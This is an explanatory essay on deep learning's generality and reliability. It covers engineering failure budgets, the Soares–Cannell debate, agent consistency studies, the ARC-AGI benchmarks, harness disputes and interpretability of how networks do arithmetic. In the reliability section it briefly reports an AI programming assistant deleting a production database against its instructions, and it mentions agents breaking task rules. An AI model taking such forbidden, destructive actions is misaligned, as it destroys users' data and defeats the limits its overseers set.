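# Does deep learning solve problems in general, and how much error can different tasks bear?

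## What is being asked, and why are the two questions linked?

Deep learning is a method of building computer programs from examples. A training algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's outputs match the examples well enough. Whatever rules the program uses to tell a dog from a cat or turn French into English are contained in those numbers, not written by a programmer. Image recognition, machine translation, chatbots and coding assistants all work this way.

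People who rely on deep learning systems want to know whether these systems can solve problems unlike those in their training, as a competent engineer can, or mainly reuse familiar patterns. They also want to know how many mistakes a given use can tolerate, because an error rate that nobody would notice in a photo album could bring down an aircraft.

The answers to the two questions depend on each other. A rule that works only on common inputs gives the same results as a method that works on every input, until a rare input appears. Someone sorting holiday photographs can ignore this difference, but the designer of a flight controller cannot, because the danger comes from rare inputs, and a good score on common inputs is weak evidence of how the controller will handle them.

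### Training, language models and agents

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. To process a photograph, the network takes in the pixels, transforms them layer by layer, and outputs an answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first layers of an image network might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces. The network learns these features during training, without a programmer specifying them.

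Training needs a measure of error, which practitioners call the loss. In the simplest case it is an average over N examples:

L(w) = (1/N) Σ loss(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_w(xᵢ) is the network's answer to example i when its weights are w, and yᵢ is the right answer. At each step, the algorithm calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower L, then moves that weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. Everything the network can do comes from repeating this step many times over a large set of examples.

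L is an average, so rare cases have little effect on it. Suppose one photograph in a thousand shows a fox in snow. A network that gets all of these wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, so training puts little pressure on it to correct the fault. The overall score would be the same if an equal number of mistakes were scattered at random.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one fragment at a time. Developers first train it on a large body of text and then refine it, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs to make similar ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from checking the answer automatically. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer.

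An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It issues an action, such as a web search or a command to a computer, receives the result, and continues from there. The software around the model that makes this possible is called the harness. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably, whereas Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the loop itself and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. The wider sense of "harness", which includes tools, memory and instructions, is more useful here.

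Judging an agent also requires a specification, a statement of what the output must do. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that finishes by reporting that it has booked the flight. The agent has succeeded if the airline's database contains a reservation, regardless of the agent's final message.

Inputs are out of distribution when they differ in kind from those in training. For a network trained on daylight photographs of dogs, a new daylight photograph of a dog is in distribution, but an X-ray of a dog is out of distribution. The distinction is much harder to make for language models, because their training text covers so much of the internet that few outsiders can say what it lacks. Generality here means the ability to solve problems that a system was neither designed nor trained for, with reasonable resources. This is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence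 as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

### How an engineer works

Engineers start with a requirement, as a commenter on *AI Is Not Software* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, explained using the steering of Tesla's Cybertruck. The designers decide what the steering must do and how rarely it may fail. They break it into parts, estimate how often each part fails, and multiply the probabilities. If the result misses the target, they add a spare or choose a better part. According to the commenter, the truck has two front steering motors, two controllers, two network links, at least two angle sensors and two power supplies. The driver loses steering only if something fails on both sides during one drive, or if one side has an unnoticed fault at the start and the other side then fails.

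If each side failed once in 10,000 drives, and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million drives. This gain depends mostly on independence, because a single programming error present in both controllers would eliminate it. Engineers know that their models leave things out, so they also build in margins, such as a motor that can handle more than the heaviest load they expect.

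Engineers then test under extreme conditions as well as normal ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation regulator, which requires tests of sensors under extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. The regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. When a test fails, engineers trace the fault to a part, repair it and test again. The search is manageable because each part has its own requirement.

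*AI Is Not Software* contrasts generative models with ordinary programs. The author of an ordinary program decides in advance what it should do and writes unit tests, which are small automatic checks of its parts. If the program fails a test, it is wrong, and someone fixes it. A generative model has no such specification. Its developers run it on benchmarks, many designed for people, and consider it a success if it does reasonably well. If they dislike something it does, they train it further or change the instructions they give it.

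The contrast is slightly overstated on both sides. Programs that pass all their unit tests still contain faults. Rewarding models for code that passes a test has also brought something like a specification into training, at least for tasks where a machine can check the result. One commenter objected that the weights are data and the program running them is software like any other, and that familiar intuitions fail only for this kind of software. Repair is still different, however. An engineer can replace a bad sensor and leave the rest of the steering as it was, while further training shifts many weights at once and its effects may extend beyond the fault that prompted it.

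### The argument between Soares and Cannell

People already disagreed in 2015 about whether any of this should worry those who build learned systems. Nate Soares explained the research strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *MIRI's Approach*, a LessWrong post from 30 July of that year. He granted that trial and error with neural networks had produced many useful applications. But he argued that developers of a machine smarter than people would want unusually high confidence in its safety before they began to test it in the world, and that they could not get that confidence from testing alone.

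His illustration came from a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting circuit lacked the capacitors a human designer would have used. Its tracks acted as a radio aerial, and it amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It met the requirement on the bench but would have been useless in a room without a computer. Tests on a simulated board would not have exposed this dependence unless someone had thought to simulate radio reception. The search was not a neural network, but the problem is the same, because the solution worked under the conditions of the search by relying on those conditions.

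Jacob Cannell, a commenter with a background in computer graphics and simulation, thought Soares was applying the standards of an older computer science that favoured exact solutions. He wrote that modern machine learning is much more like graphics, where everything is an approximation and the only issue is how much quality one gets for the resources used. People judge a new rendering technique by trying it and looking at the result, rather than by proving that it beats the old one. He compared the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, to an "army of engineers", each working on a tiny portion of the circuit. The researcher directing them needs a good understanding of the whole but can leave the details to them. He proposed to establish safety through experiments on populations of less capable systems, long before anyone built a superintelligent one.

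The optimiser resembles the army in that it divides an enormous job into tiny adjustments. It does this for vision, speech and board games alike, so it is a very general way of producing solutions. Whether the network it produces can solve an unfamiliar problem is a separate question, though people often confuse the two. The comparison also leaves out most of what makes engineers useful to the person in charge of them. Engineers write down what each part is for, and a manager can ask them why something broke, whereas the optimiser leaves only the weights.

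Soares replied that he did not expect exact solutions either. He wanted to know how to do a thing in principle before doing it in practice. In the 1970s, the builders of expert systems, programs that reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules, could have concluded that the world was so messy that only heuristics too complex to analyse would work. He said they would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, a general way of reasoning under uncertainty that made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. He suspected that more tools of that kind were still missing. Cannell disputed the history. He said graphical models had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and neural networks were finally replacing expert systems across all fields. The networks' solutions were even more complex, but humans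 did not have to write them.

Events have favoured Cannell on that last point, since the advances of the following decade came mostly from larger networks and better training. They have not favoured him on understanding. Judging from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts on the inner workings of models still describe them as poorly understood. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, had said in the same thread that the methods for finding solutions are relatively well understood but the solutions themselves are not.

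Another commenter suggested that guarantees could be statistical. In the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, one proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learned rule will err on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. In the simplest textbook version the learner chooses, from a finite set H of possible rules that includes a correct one, some rule that fits all its training examples, and the guarantee holds if the number of examples N satisfies

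N ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

The formula links the two questions better than anything else in the thread. The required number of examples, N, grows as 1/ε, so guaranteeing at most one error in a million takes ten thousand times as many examples as guaranteeing at most one in a hundred. The proof also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it gives no guarantee for cases from other distributions, however small ε is. Another commenter noted that the standard theory covers only supervised learning, where each example comes with its answer, and that comparable bounds for more complicated systems remained an open problem.

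Cannell's comparison with graphics assumes that an approximate output is good enough, a limitation that neither man dwelt on. A commenter who posted as YVLIAZ came nearest to raising it. This commenter wrote that networks had "swept the board" in perception and translation, but that formal verification (machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification), operations research and other exact work still relied on logical systems. The commenter thought a major aim should be to combine the flexibility of networks with the precision of logical systems. Networks have since taken on a good deal of exact work: coding assistants are in wide use, and in July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Logical tools such as test suites and proof assistants are still used, often to check what networks write.

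### Capable, reliable and checked

People expect consumer AI products that write programs or book flights to work every time, like other software. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this point in August 2024 in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*. Machine learning had until then succeeded, they wrote, in fields such as advertising, fraud detection and weather forecasting, where a system is useful as soon as it beats the existing method. An AI travel agent that books the right destination only 90% of the time would fail as a product. Narayanan and Kapoor called capability and reliability "somewhat orthogonal" and doubted that the techniques that get a system to 90% would get it to 100%.

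They spoke of deterministic behaviour, which isn't quite accurate, because the traveller wants the right city and a deterministic program can book the wrong one every time. Repeatability helps mainly because people can find a fault that recurs.

Arguments about AI often run together three claims that need different evidence.

A system can be general but unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each agent five times on every task in two benchmarks, one of general assistance tasks that require web browsing and file handling, and one that simulates customer service. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. The researchers scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and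 one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, because the formula measures consistency rather than capability. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and the accuracy of agents' confidence estimates, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the assistance tasks. The study covered only two benchmarks, and other harnesses might give different results. It also found that recent models estimate their confidence more accurately and break task rules less often.

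A system can be reliable but narrow. Flight-control software does one job, on inputs its designers have limited in advance, and nobody takes its reliability as a sign of intelligence. In the Princeton study, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers tentatively suggest that a larger model varies more from run to run because it has more ways to approach a task.

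A system that is unreliable alone can also be dependable within a process that checks its outputs. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. Builders of self-driving cars do something similar when they wrap a learned model in conventional software that can apply the brakes if the model's confidence drops. Such arrangements are only as dependable as the checker's ability to reject wrong outputs. In the Princeton group's judgement, an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Replit's AI programming assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it, since instructions cannot block a command that the model has already issued.

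## How can one test whether a system solves problems it was not prepared for?

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score on a task is weak evidence of intelligence. His reason was that developers can use enough training data or hand-coded knowledge to raise a system's performance on almost any single task without making it better at learning anything else. For example, a conventional chess program can beat the world champion but cannot play draughts.

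Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His definition accounts for the range of tasks, the system's prior knowledge, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differed from that experience. If two systems perform equally well on the same tasks, the one that started with less knowledge and practised less is more intelligent by this definition.

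### Contamination and targeted training

Most benchmarks are fixed lists of questions with known answers. Once someone publishes a list, copies spread across the web and can end up in the text that developers collect there to train language models. Researchers call this contamination. A model trained on the answers can score well by recalling them, and outsiders can rarely tell how much of the score came from recall.

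Keeping the questions secret prevents copying, but a developer who knows the format can still generate thousands of similar questions and train a model on them. This isn't dishonest, but it means the score depends partly on how thoroughly the developer prepared the model for that kind of question. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the newest of Chollet's benchmarks, concludes that even a carefully built static test becomes vulnerable as developers expand their training data to target it.

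There are signs that models were prepared for Chollet's own puzzles. The puzzles are coloured grids, usually given to models as grids of digits. According to *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the organisers' findings, models used the right colour for each digit without being told the code. They had probably learned it from training data about the puzzles. This shows that the models knew the format, which is less serious than having memorised solutions.

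### The grid puzzles

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, shapes might fall as if under gravity, or everything except the largest shape might disappear. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle. Solvers need no language or facts about the world, only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the ideas of an object, counting and symmetry.

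ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept this format, but its puzzles combine rules in more complicated ways. *Navigating ARC-AGI*, a guide for competitors, lists about 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. The first evaluation set is public. The organisers use the second, which is semi-private, to test commercial models, and the third, which is private, to rank competition entries, which run without internet access.

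Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI benchmarks. In December of that year an early version of OpenAI's o3 reached nearly 80%, at high cost, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The same article gives GPT-5's scores in August 2025 as 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and only 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Less than a year later Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

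Such a rise could be due to models becoming better at unfamiliar puzzles or to the puzzles becoming familiar. Probably both happened, and we can't separate the two effects from the scores alone.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmarks, responded by changing the format. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on the previous year's competition, it said the new test would require exploration, planning, memory and the ability to find a goal. It released the test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026.

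ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a screen and has some controls, but nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. People and models both have to work this out by trying things. In one game, one control rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a pattern shown on the screen. Later levels add mechanics, so players must also use what they learned in earlier levels.

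The Foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. It says humans can solve 100% of the games because at least two people without special training solved each one, but a typical person may not have solved them all.

A preview in 2025 had exposed a weakness in the scoring. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that the organisers ranked agents by the number of levels they completed and counted actions only to break ties. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game. Blind search can make a lot of progress with that many steps, and the preview's winner, Stochastic Goose, relied on brute force.

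The full benchmark therefore scores how few actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the calculation. For each game, the organisers took ten first-time players and used the second-best as the human baseline, leaving out the best as a possible outlier. If the baseline player completes a level in h actions and the agent in a actions, the agent's score for the level is

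score = min(1, (h/a)²)

If the person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the ratio is one tenth and its square is one hundredth, so the agent scores 1% for completing the level. An agent that needs 20 actions scores 25%. An agent that needs only 5 scores 100% because the score is capped, so its extra efficiency cannot make up for poor play on other levels. Later levels count more than early ones.

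The formula counts only actions that change the state of the game, so a model can reason for as long as its developer will pay for without lowering its score. The formula thus measures one part of Chollet's definition, the amount of experience a system needs, but not the computing power it uses. The Foundation reports cost separately.

### From below 1% to Claude Opus 5

At launch the best commercial model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, and Grok 4.20 scored 0%. The scores are so low partly because of the squaring, but the models also played badly.

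ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models usually identified what a single action did, but failed to fit it into a theory of the game. In a paint game, Opus 4.7 identified within six steps that one control rotated a container and another dipped it, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern. Both models also repeatedly misidentified the games as old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions on those games' rules.

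Sometimes a model completed a level with a mistaken theory of how the game worked. In a game with two characters and two targets, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported the active character. This was enough for that level, but the next one required pushing things and matching shapes, and the model kept using its theory and never recovered. The theory was a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer in some cases and fails in others of the same class, and a test that ended after the first level would not have revealed it.

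Scores then rose quickly. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an essay in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, about three months after GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

The Foundation credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic developed the model after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. Anthropic has not explained the gain. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

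Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on data from the genre, though his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used. The benchmark is also one person's test, and the key comparison involves very few games. Still, this kind of check is more informative than another run of the official test, because a model that has become better at learning in general should improve about as much on a private benchmark that nobody could have prepared for.

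### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation published the model's results the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on games that the Foundation keeps from the public.

The harnesses differ in what the model retains between requests. With the Standard harness, the model writes notes and selects which to carry forward, and it loses the rest of its reasoning. Every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter uses features the model's developer designed for managing long tasks. For Astra, it preserves the model's internal reasoning, which the Foundation cannot read, and compacts long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

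A score of 62.7% could come from an agent that completes every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or from one that matches the baseline on most levels and fails the others. The Foundation's observations favour the second explanation. It found that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's mechanics. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

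With the Provider Adapter and its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, and it is an easier standard than the second-best of ten players. Still, at least in these games, the result contradicts the view that such models need far more experience than people to learn something new.

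Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. It recorded positions, the effects of controls and unfinished plans in a compact notation it invented as it went. One plan for changing the lengths of coloured mechanisms contains the steps "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Another note records the turn and the player's coordinates, direction and whether they are carrying anything. Such notes let the model work out the result of a sequence of actions before taking any of them, which the models from the spring had largely failed to do.

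The Foundation also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and patrol movements. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human players had no such tools, so the Foundation treats these runs as the combined performance of the model and its software. Establishing what happens inside the network requires evidence other than notes or programs.

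Newer models have since improved on Astra's scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan, gives figures from the results the Foundation released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The newest models' scores deserve some caution because Faisal's article is the only source for them here.

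| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's own settings | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – | ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – | Alberto |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
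| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

### Does a harness measure the model or its builders?

A test of whether a system solves problems it was not prepared for has to account for what the builders put into the system. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a harness by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. In Chollet's terms, the builders had "bought" the skill by writing their own understanding of the known game into the software, where it was useless for anything else.

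The Provider Adapter contains no such knowledge of the games. Chollet had addressed this kind of software in the summer, after OpenAI objected to GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%. OpenAI had rerun the model with its reasoning retained and its old context summarised, and it scored 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were available to all API users (customers who run the model from their own software) and not developed for ARC-AGI-3, as long as testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

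The Provider Adapter seems fair by this standard. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it relies on documented features that any developer can call, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it proprietary and says that rival developers cannot use it.

The adapter is also arguably closer to the conditions under which people played. A human player remembers the previous move and why they made it, whereas a model on the Standard harness loses this information unless it writes down everything important. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, well above its best result on the Standard harness. Its lower scores on the Standard harness were probably due largely to a lack of memory rather than an inability to infer rules.

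The Foundation still keeps the Standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between developers, and because the Foundation believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with nothing but its own notes. Scores from both setups are legitimate, but it is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. Many reports did this when they set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that it did too. Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% on the Standard harness, while with OpenAI's settings they scored 99.9% and 38.3%. The improvement is very large either way, so the choice of harness does not explain it.

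The open competition gives some further evidence that help from builders matters less than it did. Tufa Labs won the June round with a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. The team told ARC Prize that handmade tools had hurt performance and that the model did better when it improvised. Another prizewinner warned that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the hidden ones, as one would expect if tuning to known games does not carry over. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with a score of 72.56%.

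### A small model that does only one thing

In September 2026 the technology company Cognizant described a network that solves about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. It has 75 million weights, while large language models have thousands of times as many. Training the small network from scratch and generating all its answers took a little over four hours on a single processor, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026).

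The model's builders trained it only on ARC data, with no text. This data included the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles but not their final answers. The model's vocabulary consists of ten colours and four structural markers. The builders gave every cell its coordinates so that the network did not have to learn that a grid has two dimensions. They also added recoloured, rotated, reflected and scaled copies of the training examples to teach the network that such changes leave the rule intact. Simple programmed checks then discarded answers that broke a relationship common to all the examples, and the system could submit two answers per puzzle.

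A year earlier, GPT-5 had scored about ten percentage points lower than Cognizant's model on ARC-AGI-1, though on a different set of the benchmark's puzzles. This difference doesn't show that Cognizant's model has more general intelligence than GPT-5. A score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence of generality unless one knows how the developers prepared the system.

Mithil Vakde, who trained another small model on the same benchmark, offers part of the explanation in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. Vakde says that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. Each rule is new, but a system can learn the concepts it combines in advance. Performance drops sharply when the combinations become harder, and Cognizant's single model scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

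Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that account for a puzzle's examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle.

Both systems do find rules for puzzles whose answers they have never seen, and Cognizant's model does so after far less training than any language model gets. The model does well on the part of Chollet's definition that concerns experience, but poorly on the parts that concern the range of tasks and built-in knowledge.

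In the 2026 competition, purpose-built systems, which had to work offline, scored much higher than the year before. Yi-Chia Chen, competing with the Austrian Fields Model Initiative, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, also reports that four teams passed the 85% required for the grand prize, and that Chen came second on ARC-AGI-3, 1.4 percentage points behind the winner. Doing well on both the grids and the hidden games is stronger evidence of a general method than doing well on the grids alone.

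### Is GPT-6 Astra a general intelligence?

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would look back on roughly this moment as the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and added, "I think it might be about this model."

The Foundation did not agree. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It called Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, who co-founded the ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that the evidence for calling Astra AGI was still lacking. Chollet reviewed the Foundation's post before publication.

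This verdict is consistent with Chollet's earlier position. He argued on X in March that a general intelligence would eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, because ordinary people can solve it without special help. That doesn't mean any system that solves ARC-AGI-3 is generally intelligent. When the Foundation launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

The main reservation is that the games are small and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Each game also has a definite goal, even if the player has to find it. A person who takes over a badly documented piece of software, or tries to discover why a machine keeps failing, often can't count on either. Astra can learn the rules of a closed world from little experience, which is a substantial part of what people mean by solving an unfamiliar problem. It is still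 uncertain how far that ability extends to open worlds.

Astra's results on other measures were more mixed. TNW reports that it scored the same as the model it replaced on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in the version used at launch. It invented fewer facts on one knowledge test but did worse on simulated banking support and on reasoning over long documents. Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index the next day, so the index score is limited evidence. Even so, a better general ability to learn should have improved Astra's results on more tests.

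Cost also matters to the claim of human efficiency. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. Even if that covered all 110 games outside the public set, the cost was about $171 per game. The Foundation paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra therefore cost considerably more than people, although it needed fewer actions. This difference in cost may not last, since prices for a given level of performance have been falling.

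The Foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. Faisal reports that the benchmark will focus on tasks that require people or machines to invent new ideas rather than apply known ones.

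## Do networks learn procedures or collections of shortcuts?

A procedure, unlike a shortcut, gives the right answer for every input of a given kind, however large. Long addition is a procedure because it works for two numbers of any length. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that deep networks do well on inputs close to their training examples and poorly on others. We would expect this pattern if they learned mostly shortcuts.

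Test scores on familiar inputs could not show whether networks had learned procedures or collections of shortcuts. Researchers have since found better evidence by examining the calculations inside networks and by making problems longer until the networks fail.

### An exact method for clock arithmetic

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7.

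The network soon got every training sum right but did poorly on sums it hadn't seen, so it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. One step around a circle of 113 numbers is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 lies at 318.6 degrees and 20 at 63.7 degrees. These angles add up to 382.3 degrees, or 22.3 degrees past a full turn, which is the position of 7.

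The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w is the angle of one step. A matching identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

On the circle described above, 7 would score 1 and 8 would score 0.998, so a slight inaccuracy could change the answer. The network avoids this by using several circles with larger steps. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. If all five count equally, 7 scores a total of 5, while 6 and 8 each score about −2.

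The researchers confirmed that the network depends on this method. When they removed the five frequencies that correspond to these circles, accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, performance improved slightly.

This is a procedure, although it covers only 113 numbers. Even with long training, grokking did not occur without regularisation, which here steadily shrinks the weights and so gradually removes the memorised sums.

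Later studies found related methods in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. The model had learned to add numbers shown as pictures, and the study found the same trigonometric identities in it.

The method networks use for multiplication modulo a prime number seemed less orderly, because researchers found a jumble of frequencies instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the jumble to their use of mathematics suited to addition. The right analysis shows that the network converts multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. For example, the successive powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, which are the second and third powers, one adds 2 and 3 and looks up the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication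 gives the same answer, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. An orderly method can therefore look like a collection of partial rules when researchers analyse it with the wrong tool.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms, even for a task as simple as modular addition.

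### Ordinary arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models, including versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The models were given prompts such as "226 − 68 =", which they had to answer immediately.

The researchers looked for the components responsible for arithmetic by replacing one component's activity with its activity on a different arithmetic problem, then measuring how much the answer's probability changed. In the smaller Llama model, the components they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on arithmetic. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in the middle and later layers.

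Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Many of them each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

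They tested the explanation by switching off all neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on the sums that matched the type fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and by less on other sums. Accuracy on the matching sums didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

The method fails on some sums. The sums that the model got wrong had, on average, more neurons whose rules applied than the sums it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. Counting the rules that apply to a sum therefore doesn't predict whether the model will get it wrong.

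Nikankin and colleagues also examined copies of another model, Pythia, saved during training. The partial rules were already the main mechanism in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and they remained so until training ended. An exact method never replaced them, unlike in the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

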